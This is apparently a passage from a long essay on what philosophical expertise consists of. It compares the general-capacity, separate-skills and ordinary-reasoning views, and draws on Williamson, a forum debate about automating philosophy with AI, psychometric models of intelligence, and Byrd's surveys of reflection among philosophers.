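Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, examine the expertise defence, the claim that trained philosophers' judgments about cases resist the biases that experimenters have found in lay people's judgments. In their view, both sides of the debate over it had treated expertise as a single package of general skills that most philosophers share and can use on a wide range of problems. They propose that some philosophers have specific skills that work only on a narrow range of problems.

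One argument for separate skills is that people seem to use different mental processes to judge different cases. To decide whether a character in a thought experiment knows something, people probably use their everyday ability to work out what others are thinking, and they are liable to judge the character as if he had information that only they have. Emotion seems to matter more when they consider pushing a man off a footbridge to save others, and hearing that case first can change their verdict on the next one. A philosopher who has learned to guard against one of these errors may still make the other.

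Egler and Ross also distinguish between the purposes for which philosophers use imaginary cases. In what they call a standard use, the philosopher elicits a judgment and uses it as evidence for or against a claim, as Gettier did. In an aporetic use, the case elicits conflicting judgments, and the puzzlement leads people to draw new distinctions. Newcomb's problem is one of their examples. In a critical use, the philosopher asks which features of a case produce a judgment, and whether the judgment deserves any weight. Frank Jackson first used his story about Mary in the standard way, to argue that physical facts are not all the facts. Years later he used it critically, arguing that the intuition that she learns something rests on a mistaken idea of perceptual experience.

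People can therefore need different skills for the same story, depending on what they are doing with it. These skills need not match the usual fields of philosophy. Egler and Ross mention evidence that moral considerations affect whether people say somebody knows something, so an epistemologist may sometimes need to guard against the same errors as a moral philosopher.

They defend only one narrow skill, which involves an old argument about perception. A straight stick looks bent in water. A. J. Ayer argued that the viewer must be directly aware of something other than the stick, a "sense-datum" that really has the shape the stick appears to have. J. L. Austin replied by examining verbs like "appears" and "seems". If someone says a church seems to be gothic, listeners normally assume the speaker thinks it is. Ayer did not mean to imply that the viewer thinks the stick is bent, but Austin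 suspected that the verbs' ordinary meaning was causing confusion. Later experiments by Fischer and others support him. People tend to infer that the viewer is inclined to believe things are as they look, even when the description makes this implausible. This inference conflicts with the statement that the stick is straight, and the conflict makes it easy to conclude that the viewer is aware of something else.

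Egler and Ross take this as evidence that training in the analysis of ordinary language can protect philosophers from this bias. They do not claim that it protects against other biases, and they recommend agnosticism about other practices until someone has investigated them. Even this modest defence is incomplete, because the experiments suggest that Austin was right about these verbs, but Egler and Ross do not compare people trained in his method with people who lack the training.

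That there are many biases also doesn't prove that there are many skills, because a single habit of asking what might be distorting a judgment could help with several biases. A person would still have to know which distortions to look for.

### The sample problems step by step

Philosophers working on boxes, coins and trolleys do several things in each case, and only some of them are the same. The work divides roughly into seven steps:

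| Step | Newcomb's problem | Gettier's case | Trolley problem | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the story as told | Don't ask how the predictor does it | Don't ask why Smith counted coins | Don't look for a way to warn the men | Yes |
| Work out what can be checked | Calculate the average winnings | Check that Smith's conclusion follows and is true | Count who lives and who dies | Partly |
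| Reach a verdict | Which choice is rational? | Does Smith know? | What may the bystander do? | No |
| State a principle | Choose what does better in every state | Knowledge must not rest on a false belief | Don't use a plan that needs the victim | In form only |
| Find a case against it | The student who won't study | The stopped clock | The looped track | In form only |
| Draw a distinction | Causing the million or being a sign of it | Knowing or being right by luck | Injuring someone or failing to help | No |
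| Amend the principle or accept the result | Limit dominance to choices with no influence | Add a condition to knowledge | Explain the loop or give up the verdict | Yes |

The steps that recur across the three problems look like evidence for a general capacity. Someone who has learned to accept the details of one strange hypothetical case can probably do the same with others. Weighing a principle against an unwelcome consequence also seems to be much the same task in each problem, though people need some sense of how unwelcome the consequence is.

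The two views disagree most about finding counterexamples to a principle. To devise her trolley case with a bent track, Thomson had to suspect that the layout of the track might matter to the principle. Devising the stopped-clock case requires a sense of how a person can be right by accident without having reasoned from anything false. Someone who is good at inventing cases about luck may not know which change to the track would test a moral principle. McPeck's warning applies here because each row of the table names an achievement that people might reach by different means in different columns.

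A believer in separate skills could add that the steps that recur across problems are the easy ones. For example, a person doesn't have to be a good philosopher to set aside the question of how the predictor in Newcomb's problem works. If good and mediocre philosophers differ mainly in their verdicts, counterexamples and distinctions, competence could consist mostly of separate skills even though the procedure looks the same from one problem to the next. Testing this would require scoring people on each step separately.

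### How finely to divide the skills

Anyone who believes in separate skills must also say roughly how many there are. Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* is about a study of Polish undergraduates by Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel, who compare three answers. Students might learn one method for judging cases in any area of philosophy, a skill for each subfield, such as ethics, or skills so specific that they affect only some of the judgments within a subfield. The results fitted only the third answer, but the researchers were not satisfied with it because it would be true even if every case required its own skill. They doubt that the ability to make a single kind of judgment counts as a skill.

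Dividing skills that finely also makes the view impossible to refute. If someone handles the boxes well and the twins badly, a defender can always say that these are two skills. Dividing them by field makes each skill too broad. Ethics includes both trolley problems and the moral status of insects, and a skill that helped with both would already be fairly general. Ennis's complaint about vague domains therefore applies within philosophy as much as it did in the debate about schools.

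It would be better to describe a skill by what it does and predict where it should help. People who are good at distinguishing causes from signs should do well with the boxes, the twins and the pleasant habit. They should also be good at interpreting medical statistics, but no better than others with Smith's coins. If their scores followed this pattern, we would have discovered a real skill that isn't limited to one field.

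One could also accept both kinds of ability. Kirk Ludwig, whom Buckwalter quotes, says that philosophers develop a general expertise in conducting thought experiments as well as expertise in different fields of inquiry. This may well be true, but it leaves open how much each kind contributes to philosophical competence.

### First attempts at a new problem

People sometimes do well on a problem unlike any they have practised on. When Nozick first wrote about Newcomb's problem, there was no literature on it to learn from, yet he identified the conflict between two principles that philosophers still argue about. He can't have learned to do this by solving Newcomb problems. Even Evans, in a passage McPeck quotes, says some evidence suggests that people can reason correctly where they have no relevant experience.

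The best reply is that people approach new problems by combining old skills in new ways. Willingham says that people can recognise the familiar parts of a complex problem and that the solutions they remember can be "snapped together". Someone choosing between package holidays, for example, uses arithmetic learned for other purposes. Similarly, a person reading about Newcomb's problem for the first time may already know how to weigh a gamble, how to tell a cause from a symptom, and how to challenge a rule by finding an exception.

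This reply explains why first attempts are often good in some parts and poor in others. It also suggests that Newcomb's problem is hard because two familiar rules apply at once and past experience does not settle which one to follow.

Someone solving a new problem still has to choose which old skills to use and decide what to do when they conflict. If people use the same ability to do this for every new problem, that ability is a general one. A defender of separate skills may answer that people need no such ability. On this view, the word "predictor" in Newcomb's problem makes people think of probabilities, the sealed box makes them think that the contents are already fixed, and they follow whichever thought is more familiar. This would explain why people find opposite answers obvious, but not how some of them go on to find a reason for limiting the principle of dominance, which neither association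 would have given them.

A researcher could test the reply by measuring how well people perform each part of a new problem on its own. If those scores predict who solves the whole problem, people need little beyond the separate skills. If two people do equally well on every part but one regularly does better on new problems of very different kinds, that person has an ability the separate skills do not explain.

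## The view that philosophy uses only ordinary reasoning

On the third view, good philosophers are simply good reasoners who apply their reasoning to questions about knowledge, choice and killing. An ability that helps with new problems of every kind need not be specifically philosophical. A person who has it might be just as good at finding the fault in a boiler or the gap in a witness's story.

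Timothy Williamson is the main defender of the view that philosophy is not exceptional. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he describes much of philosophy as "the unusually systematic and unrelenting application of ways of thinking" that people need in many other kinds of inquiry.

### Ordinary judgments about strange cases

Philosophers often call verdicts like Gettier's "intuitions", and some have thought that a special faculty produces them. Williamson thinks an intuition is simply a judgment, or a readiness to make one. A reader who decides that Smith lacks knowledge is doing much the same thing as a juror who decides whether a witness knew that a gun was loaded or only guessed. Imagining a case is ordinary too. A driver who has narrowly missed a cyclist may ask herself whether she would have stopped in time on a wet road, and answer from what she knows about brakes and rain.

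Williamson expects philosophical judgments to inherit moderate reliability from the everyday thinking they are part of. He admits he could not prove this to a determined sceptic, but says a natural scientist could not defend her methods to one either.

If philosophers' reasoning is reliable because ordinary thinking is, it presumably has the same faults. Williamson (2021), in *Degrees of Freedom*, suggests that people judging imaginary cases may rely on rules of thumb that are perhaps universal but not perfectly reliable, and that philosophers' current methods are inadequate for detecting the resulting errors. He thinks analytic philosophers make this worse by treating a more flexible theory as a better one. A flexible enough theory will fit any set of verdicts, including mistaken ones, which scientists call overfitting. For example, if Thomson's verdict on the loop came from a faulty rule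 of thumb, adding an exception for looped tracks would be overfitting. Williamson has elsewhere defended philosophers' training against experimental critics, but on this account we should still expect trained philosophers to make many of the same mistakes as other people.

Some puzzles that seem to arise only for philosophy also arise elsewhere. Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, discusses a theory on which a sentence expresses the set of possible worlds where it is true. If philosophical truths could not have been otherwise, they are true in every possible world and so all express the same thing as "0 = 0", which makes philosophy seem pointless. But the theory has the same problem with ordinary sentences. "There are 17² tiles on the floor" and "There are 289 tiles on the floor" are true in exactly the same worlds, yet someone who has counted along the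 sides of a square floor and is bad at multiplication may believe only the first. The problem therefore comes from the theory of meaning and would exist even if nobody did philosophy. Examples like this remove one reason for thinking philosophy special, though people might still need unusual skill to diagnose such puzzles.

### A science without experiments

In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's centenary, Williamson calls philosophy a science in the broad sense, which covers any systematic and critical inquiry based on evidence. Mathematics and history are also sciences in this sense, but not in the narrow sense that covers physics, chemistry and biology. Williamson once told a firm believer in natural science that anyone who wanted to know what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg would ask a historian, not a physicist. The man replied that history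 was not a source of knowledge, but he did not know what to say about mathematics.

Williamson holds that a philosopher's evidence is everything she knows, including logical proofs, common sense and the findings of other sciences. In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Timothy Williamson*, he says that people in other subjects sometimes do nearly everything that philosophers do, but that philosophers do some of it much more, particularly elaborate and fantastical thought experiments. He considers philosophy much more like theoretical physics than experimental physics, and allows that it may be a very old but very immature science.

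None of this settles what makes someone good at philosophy, because philosophy could be one science among many and still demand skills that the others don't. Mathematics and history are both sciences in the broad sense, but we don't expect a good historian to be a good mathematician.

Williamson himself gives examples of such differences. In the interview he says that experiments require distinctive skills that few philosophers have, so philosophers who want to run them do better to work with psychologists. In the lecture he complains that philosophers have no training in building simplified models and often dismiss a model just because it is unrealistic, which is like rejecting a model of the solar system because it treats the Earth as a point. These philosophers presumably reason well in general, but many misunderstand a standard scientific technique when they first encounter it.

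Williamson's claim is also about methods, and he tells readers to give up the idea that philosophers have only one. Ordinary reasoning might itself be a collection of separate skills. He does not claim that one ordinary ability accounts for most of the difference between good and bad philosophers.

### Small steps

In *Philosophy and Common Sense 3*, Sunday-Grève and Williamson (2022) discuss the objection that philosophy, if it is a science, should have made more progress. Williamson replies that critics misunderstand how other sciences progress. Scientists rarely discover new laws of nature and more often replace one simplified model with a better one. A biologist who wonders why so many species have two sexes has no three-sex species to experiment on, but she can model one and work out how mating would go.

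Philosophers also use simplified models. When they use lotteries to study uncertainty, they usually assume that the person buying a ticket knows exactly how many tickets there are. Real buyers don't know this, but the calculations would be unmanageable without the assumption. Newcomb's problem is arguably a model of the same sort. Its predictor is imaginary, but the story separates what a choice causes from what it indicates, which are hard to tell apart in everyday decisions. If philosophers advance by improving such models, progress does not require a genius, and many people of ordinary talent can each contribute a little.

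Williamson also points out that philosophy overlaps with subjects that plainly make progress. Philosophers of language and linguists often work on the same questions, so if the linguists are making progress, the philosophers must be too. This is convincing for the questions they share, but those tend to be questions on which there are data, such as what speakers of a language say. There are no such data on whether the bystander may throw the switch. For moral philosophy, Williamson claims only the messy and controversial progress typical of theories about human beings.

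Restall (2025), in *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, finds much to appreciate in Williamson's preference for rigour and formal models. But he argues that Williamson's more surprising conclusions, such as that everything that exists does so necessarily, depend on an idiosyncratic understanding of logic and semantics. If Restall is right, two careful philosophers can work in much the same way and reach very different conclusions because they began with different logical tools.

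### From shared methods to automated philosophy

The April 2026 forum post *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* considers what Williamson's view would imply for AI. It argues that if developers can build systems that automate the natural and formal sciences, they can also build systems that automate philosophy, since otherwise philosophy would be exceptional, contrary to Williamson's view. The argument relies mainly on two of his claims. The first is that the methods of philosophy and science overlap, so a system that can carry out those of science should be able to carry out those of philosophy. The second is that philosophy progresses in small steps, so developers could set many copies of a system to work on different parts of a problem at once.

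Both steps need extra assumptions. The shared methods would have to include the hard parts of philosophy, such as finding the right distinction, as well as calculating and checking logic. Using many copies works only if someone can tell a small advance from a small mistake. A program can discard the failures when a thousand copies attempt a proof, but somebody has to judge their explanations of Thomson's loop, and the copies may build on bad explanations that the judge accepts.

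Wei Dai doubts that philosophy and science are so similar. In a 2023 comment quoted in the post, he says that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the methods people use to make progress in the two look different, at least superficially. He would therefore find it "suspicious" if the same AI methods happened to work equally well for both. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson, but isn't confident, and wrote the post partly so that more people would consider Williamson's side.

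A commenter beneath the post points out that mathematicians have formal logic and set theory, which specify what counts as a proof, and that science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of learning from data. The learner considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives each one a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. The learner discards programs whose output conflicts with the observations and uses the rest to predict what comes next. The commenter concedes that both formal accounts are very far from perfect, but knows of nothing "even remotely like them" for philosophy, and asks how Williamson could explain this if philosophy is just another science.

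One possible answer is that people can use a method long before anyone formalises it. Mathematicians proved theorems for over two thousand years before they had set theory, and nobody has formalised what historians do. Solomonoff induction also leaves out some of what scientists do. It resembles the machine Dai imagined in 2010, which could never detect that its starting assumptions were wrong, whereas scientists sometimes revise their assumptions about what a good explanation looks like.

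A better answer is that people understand scientific methods because they can see which ones lead to correct predictions. Philosophers rarely get such feedback, which would explain the difference Dai noticed even if they reason in the same way as scientists. But developers need this feedback too, since they must know which arguments succeeded before they can train a system to produce more of them. Dai could therefore be wrong about the methods but right that AI systems will improve more slowly at philosophy.

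### Ethics as a human practice

Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, takes a position between the two. He thinks a lot of philosophy is plausibly an extension of clear conceptual reasoning, together with logic, attention to empirical facts, and rules of thumb that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simpler theories. This is close to Williamson's view, but Carlsmith suspects that some of philosophy, especially ethics, depends on habits of reflection peculiar to humans.

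One of Carlsmith's examples is the use of pigs in medical experiments. People have to extend their moral practices from familiar cases to this one. Even people who share the same values may extend these practices differently, and there may be no single correct way to do it. They can still care a great deal about which way is chosen, because one of them is their own, even if they could not describe it. In his view, teaching a machine to do this may be less like teaching it mathematics, where all rational beings might be expected to agree, and more like raising it in a particular culture.

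Similarly, judges in two countries can reason equally well and decide the same new case differently, because each extends the precedents of her own courts. To sit in the other's court, a judge would have to learn its law, however well she reasoned. A machine with the wrong training might likewise follow every argument about the surgeon and the bystander and still draw conclusions that no human would accept.

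Carlsmith presents this as a possibility. He allows that there may be an objectively right way to do all of philosophy, and that humans themselves may differ in how they would extend their values. He also suspects that the problem reaches beyond ethics. When scientists change their picture of the world, whether an old concept still applies may depend partly on how inclined people are to keep using it.

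This conflicts with another of Williamson's claims, that philosophers study things themselves and not the concepts of them. The post compares someone who studies parthood to an ornithologist, who studies birds and not the concept of a bird. A commenter replies that parthood seems far less distinct from people's concept of it than birds do from the concept of a bird. If the commenter is right, someone who theorises about parthood may be partly describing a human way of thinking, which other intelligent beings need not share.

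Carlsmith's view has an odd consequence for the evidence. If everyone who takes a test grew up with much the same moral practices, those practices will not explain who scores higher. The scores might then suggest that ethics takes nothing but ordinary reasoning, even if it takes more. The missing ingredient would show only in a being that lacked it. Studies of people and studies of language models could therefore point in different directions without either being wrong. (Carlsmith himself expects advanced systems to acquire the ability eventually, and worries more about whether they will be inclined to use it.)

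### How to tell the views apart

The general-capacity view and the ordinary-reasoning view are easy to confuse. The "broader faculty of reason" that Bentham's Bulldog inferred from evolution would fit either view. The two views make different predictions only if the general capacity is more than skill at reasoning.

A researcher could look for that something by testing people on ethics, on decision theory, and on reasoning that has nothing to do with philosophy. Suppose that scores in ethics and decision theory correlate at 0.5, and that each correlates at 0.7 with general reasoning. The correlation that remains between the two fields after allowing for general reasoning is

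(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02.

Almost no correlation between the two fields is left after controlling for general reasoning, as the ordinary-reasoning view predicts. If each field correlated with general reasoning at only 0.4, the remaining correlation would be (0.5 − 0.16) / 0.84, or about 0.40, and people who did well in both fields would have something else in common. This might be a capacity for philosophy or an interest in it, or the reasoning test might be a poor one.

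The table below is based on the assumptions that the general capacity is distinct from ordinary reasoning and that ordinary reasoning is largely one ability. The last column gives predictions that two of the views share, so evidence for them can count only against the third. Carlsmith's predictions would mostly match the ordinary-reasoning column, except that language models might do worse in ethics than their other reasoning would suggest.

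| Evidence | One general capacity | Many separate skills | Ordinary reasoning only | Shared by two views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between people | Scores in different fields of philosophy correlate, even among people who reason equally well elsewhere | Scores correlate only where the problems need the same skill | Scores correlate, but hardly at all among people who reason equally well elsewhere | General capacity and ordinary reasoning: scores correlate across distant fields |
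| Trained philosophers | They do better than equally good reasoners on every kind of philosophical problem | They do better only on the kinds of problem they have practised | They are more systematic, but share most of other people's biases | Separate skills and ordinary reasoning: training gives no general protection against bias |
| Transfer of learning | Training in one field of philosophy helps in the others, and helps more than training in mathematics or science | Training helps with similar problems and little else | Any training that improves reasoning helps in philosophy, whatever its subject | General capacity and ordinary reasoning: far transfer occurs within philosophy |
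| Language models | Models are about equally good in every field of philosophy, but may be worse at philosophy than at mathematics | Models are good at some philosophical problems and bad at others, depending on their training | Models improve at philosophy as they improve at mathematics and science | General capacity and separate skills: models can improve at mathematics without improving at philosophy |

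## How abilities vary between people

If philosophers rely on one general capacity, people who do well in ethics should also tend to do well in decision theory and the theory of knowledge. Psychologists have studied a similar question about intelligence for more than a century, with far more data than anyone has about philosophy. They found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, but they still disagree about why.

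### Spearman's common factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman pointed out that pupils who did better than average in one school subject or mental test tended to do better in the others. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that researchers find the same positive correlations in many populations, whatever kind of mental task they use.

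In Spearman's explanation, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes it in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), a pupil's mark in English is the sum of three things: a general factor that affects every subject, a specific factor that affects only English, and random noise. The specific factors are unrelated to each other, so the general factor, which psychologists call g, accounts for all the correlation between subjects.

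This theory makes a precise prediction. If two tests share nothing except g, the correlation between them equals the product of their separate correlations with g. Suppose that four tests correlate with g at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first and third should then correlate at 0.63, the second and fourth at 0.48, the first and fourth at 0.54, and the second and third at 0.56. It follows that

0.63 × 0.48 = 0.54 × 0.56.

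Spearman looked for equalities of this kind throughout his tables of correlations and treated them as a sign of a general factor. They held closely enough in his own data but not in larger and more varied collections of tests. Later psychologists therefore added factors that affect only some tests, and kept the name g for the leading factor. Shalizi estimates that g usually describes between a quarter and two thirds of the variation in intelligence-test scores, and more often about a third.

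Psychologists find such factors by factor analysis, a method of replacing many correlated measurements with a few weighted sums. The method can be applied to any correlated measurements. Shalizi applies it to ten facts about different models of car, such as price, weight and horsepower, and gets two factors that together describe 83% of the variation. The first is roughly the car's size, which is a useful summary but not a component of the car that makes it both heavy and expensive.

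If all the correlations in a table are positive, the algebra of factor analysis guarantees a general factor, called g. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore distinguish using g to summarize test scores, which is largely undisputed, from treating it as a real capacity that causes those scores, which many people dispute.

### Many skills that look like one

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, thought of another explanation for why test scores correlate. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, credit him with realising as early as 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's general factor. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, that each test draws on a sample of them, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

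His idea is easy to apply to philosophy. Suppose that philosophers use 100 independent skills, and that ethics, epistemology, decision theory and the philosophy of mind each draw at random on 50 of them. A person's score in a field is the sum of their levels in its 50 skills. Any two fields share 25 skills on average, so their scores should correlate at about

25 / 50 = 0.5.

The overlap depends on the draw, but it will usually be between 20 and 30 skills, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

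A researcher who saw only the scores might summarise them by their first component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation as possible. When k scores all correlate with each other at r, the first component takes a share of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Here that is

(1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 62.5%.

If the four scores were unrelated, the figure would be 25%. Only about six of the 100 skills help in every field, and they matter no more than the other 94. But the researcher could easily conclude that one capacity largely explains performance in all four fields, since a single factor that correlated with each field at about 0.71 would produce the same table.

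Spearman's equalities would not expose the mistake. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a critical history of the dispute, gives the expected correlation between two tests that use proportions p₁ and p₂ of the bonds as √(p₁p₂). If the bonds are 100 skills, a field that used 80 of them and a field that used 20 would correlate at √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. This is the product of √0.8 and √0.2, so each field behaves as if it had its own correlation with a general factor, and the equalities hold on average.

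Shalizi ran a larger version on a computer. He gave 1,000 imaginary people 2,766 independent abilities and scored them on 11 tests, the number in one widely used intelligence scale. Each test drew on at least 232 abilities, and only three abilities helped with all 11. One factor still described 47.8% of the variation, and the scores passed a standard check for whether a single factor was enough. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times with new draws, the average was 29%. Shalizi does not offer the simulation as a picture of how people think, and real intelligence tests, unlike his simulated ones, fail the check for a single factor. His argument challenges the evidence for g, but he says it doesn't show that g is unreal.

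A correlation of 0.5 between ethics and decision theory would count against the strict form of the separate-skills view, because people with only problem-specific skills should show almost no correlation between distant fields. It would still be compatible with a looser form, in which skills can apply to several fields without being general. In the example with 100 skills, about 69 help in at least two fields, but none is general.

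Van der Maas and colleagues report three objections to Thomson's model from Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who defended g. First, some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. Second, some tests that look unrelated correlate highly, while repeating a string of digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating it backwards. Third, brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas damage to widely shared bonds should affect many. The first objection suggests a study of philosophers. If an exercise in spotting invalid arguments predicted the quality of their work in every field as well as a long examination did, it would be hard to explain that result by the number of skills the exercise uses.

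Jensen (1986) also points out that the general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate highly with each other, provided that each set is large and varied. Thomson's model would also predict this, because two large and varied sets of tests will call on most of the same bonds, even if no single bond is important.

Tredoux's more basic objection is that the model works only if any bond can help with any test, and anything that can help with any test is already a piece of general ability. On this view, Thomson's bonds are Spearman's g divided into pieces, so it is unsurprising that they add up to g. The objection is fair against some of Thomson's bolder statements, such as that the laws of probability alone produce the pattern. It has less force for philosophy, where people care about the size of the pieces. A teacher might correct a philosopher's particular weakness at telling causes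 from signs, but could not fix the lack of a general capacity in this piecemeal way.

Correlations between scores can't decide between the two models. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, call them "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about the brain. In his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi wonders whether other features of the scores might distinguish the models, but he says he may have missed something. Teaching people one skill and seeing which scores rise would be a more direct test.

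### Skills that help each other grow

On a third account, separate abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each one helps the others to develop. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism and compare the mind to a lake. Lakes with cleaner water might also have more plants and more kinds of fish. The parts of a lake affect each other, so a biologist can explain this pattern without supposing that the good lakes contain more of some single ingredient. In the same way, a child with a better short-term memory learns good strategies more easily, and these let the child use short-term memory more efficiently.

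Their model borrows an equation that ecologists use for populations:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) × Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Here xᵢ is a person's level in ability i, aᵢ controls how fast it grows, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when xᵢ equals Kᵢ plus the total help from the other abilities. Suppose there are only two abilities, each helps the other with M = 0.2, and their unaided limits vary between people independently and by the same amount. Their final levels will correlate at 2M/(1 + M²), or about 0.38, even though nobody has a general capacity and the two abilities have no part in common.

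A student of philosophy might develop in this way. Someone who learns about probability can follow more of the literature on knowledge, and the distinctions she learns there may help her understand debates in decision theory. If so, abilities in different fields that were uncorrelated at first would become correlated as students learned more of each field. Researchers could look for this by testing the same students at the beginning and end of a degree, as long as they allowed for those who dropped out. The effect may also reverse among professionals. Van der Maas and colleagues mention that becoming an expert in chess takes time away from other specialisations, and a philosopher who spends ten years on ethics similarly has less time for logic.

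Mutualism makes it hard to infer the effects of training from a correlation. Abilities in two fields might correlate strongly among adults because each helped the other develop over years of study, even if a single course in one field had no measurable effect on ability in the other.

### How grading and selection distort the scores

Apart from any dispute about causes, a study of philosophers could get the correlations between their abilities badly wrong. Two especially likely problems are that philosophical ability is hard to grade and that professional philosophers are a very unusual group.

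A grader who is tired or out of sympathy with an essay adds noise to its mark. Statisticians describe the noise by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Noise in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.8, and the measure of each has a reliability of 0.6, the researcher will on average observe

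0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.48.

Someone who took the correlation of 0.48 at face value would think the two abilities are much more separate than they are. The researcher could have two people grade every essay, measure how well their marks agree, and correct for the disagreement. This accounts for noise from graders but not for luck in the questions. A candidate who thought about stopped clocks the week before will do well on a Gettier question whoever marks it. The correlation can also come out too high if one person grades both the ethics and the decision theory essays and favours good prose, because the same candidates will gain marks in both.

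Noise is also dangerous in a test of the ordinary-reasoning view. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that ethics and decision theory correlate at 0.5 and each correlates at 0.7 with general reasoning, so that allowing for general reasoning leaves almost nothing. Now suppose that the reasoning test has a reliability of only 0.6. Each field's correlation with it falls to about 0.54, and the correlation that seems to remain between the fields is

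(0.5 − 0.294) / (1 − 0.294) ≈ 0.29.

The researcher would announce a special capacity for philosophy and would really have found a bad reasoning test.

Selection can be even more misleading. Imagine 100 graduates, of whom 35 are good at both ethics and decision theory, 15 are good only at ethics, 15 are good only at decision theory, and 35 are good at neither. The two abilities correlate at 0.4. A university then hires everyone who is good at at least one of the two. Among the 65 people it hires, everyone who is poor at ethics is good at decision theory, compared with only 70% of those who are good at ethics. A psychologist who studied this faculty would find a correlation of −0.3 and might conclude that the two abilities interfere with each other.

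Universities reject people who are weak at everything, but a philosopher with one striking talent can have a good career without a second. We should therefore expect philosophical abilities to correlate less among professionals than among people in general. This makes a weak correlation among professionals poor evidence for separate skills. A strong one would be better evidence for a general ability than its size suggests.

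### Reflection among philosophers

There are good data on one ability that philosophers seem to need, which is resisting a tempting wrong answer. Psychologists use reflection tests, which consist of questions like this one. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but a quick check shows that the answer is 5. *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (Byrd 2022) reports that people who reflect more on problems in mathematics have also reflected more on problems in logic, physics and probability. So whatever the tests measure is somewhat general outside philosophy.

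Jonathan Livengood and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with more philosophical training do better on such tests. Byrd found the same in two surveys, of 594 people in 2014 and 705 in 2019. He recruited the 2019 respondents mainly through philosophy blogs and a mailing list, and added some from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The correlation between graduate study in philosophy and the number of correct answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.38, depending on the test and the survey. Among the 2019 respondents with such training, those who had studied philosophy for longer also did better. These results don't show whether studying philosophy makes people more reflective or whether reflective people are more likely to stay in the field.

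On the original three-question test, Byrd's first group averaged 2.34 correct answers. He compares this with another study, in which Yale students averaged 1.98, Mechanical Turk workers 1.39 and residents of New Haven 1.01. The comparison slightly overstates philosophers' advantage, because 28% of the people in the 2014 survey had seen such questions before. Byrd also labels the whole group "philosophers", although about 267 of them neither had a doctorate in philosophy nor were candidates for one. Those people may still have been students or keen readers. For the second survey, Byrd added 14 less familiar questions, most of them not mathematical. In one, Ann's father has five daughters, four of them named Lala, Lele, Lili and Lolo, and the respondent must name the fifth.

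These figures also show the effect of selection. Scores varied less in Byrd's 2014 group than among the Mechanical Turk workers in the other study, with standard deviations of 0.90 and 1.22. If another ability correlated with reflection at 0.5 among the workers, the usual formula for selection gives a correlation of about 0.39 in a group whose scores vary as little as Byrd's. Scores among only the philosophers with doctorates would probably vary even less.

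Byrd wanted to know whether philosophers are so reflective that their scores hardly differ, which would keep the scores from predicting anything about them. He found no support for this, since reflection did predict some of his respondents' opinions. But he calculated those links in samples that combined trained philosophers with other people. In the 2019 survey, only about 280 of the 705 respondents had a doctorate or were candidates for one. The links may therefore come partly from the non-philosophers, and we cannot use them to determine how much professional philosophers differ in reflection in ways that matter.

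Byrd measured these opinions with 19 questions from the PhilPapers surveys, which David Bourget and David Chalmers designed to find out what professional philosophers believe. The questions cover most of philosophy, including the mind, time, free will, God, ethics, science and personal identity. Byrd gave people without a doctorate a plain-English version. For instance, he asked professionals to choose between compatibilism and incompatibilism, and everyone else whether free will is possible if every event is determined. He scored each answer from −2 to 2 according to which side the person took and how firmly.

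The table gives the 2019 correlations between several opinions and the number of correct answers on the new reflection test. Byrd then checked whether reflection still predicted the opinions after controlling for philosophical training, numeracy, logical skill, open-mindedness, personality, age and gender.

| Opinion | Correlation with correct answers | Did reflection still predict it after the controls? |
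|---|---|---|
| God exists | −0.35 | Yes, but only through the number of tempting wrong answers |
| The mind is physical | 0.29 | No |
| Politics should favour equality over liberty | 0.24 | No |
| Science describes the real nature of the world | 0.23 | Yes |
| One should turn the trolley | 0.19 | No |
| A name such as "Santa Claus" need not refer to anything that exists | 0.17 | Yes |
| Ethics is about duties, not consequences | 0.00 | Not tested, as there was no correlation to explain |

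Byrd tested eight opinions with these controls, and reflection still correlated with three of them. One of the three correlations, the one for names, is doubtful because it ran in the opposite direction in 2014. Byrd suggests that the earlier result was a fluke or that a change in the wording of the question reversed it. More reflective people were also more willing to turn the trolley, but no more inclined to accept consequentialism, the general theory that only outcomes matter. If reflection led people towards correct moral views in general, one might have expected it to affect both answers.

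### Rationality apart from intelligence

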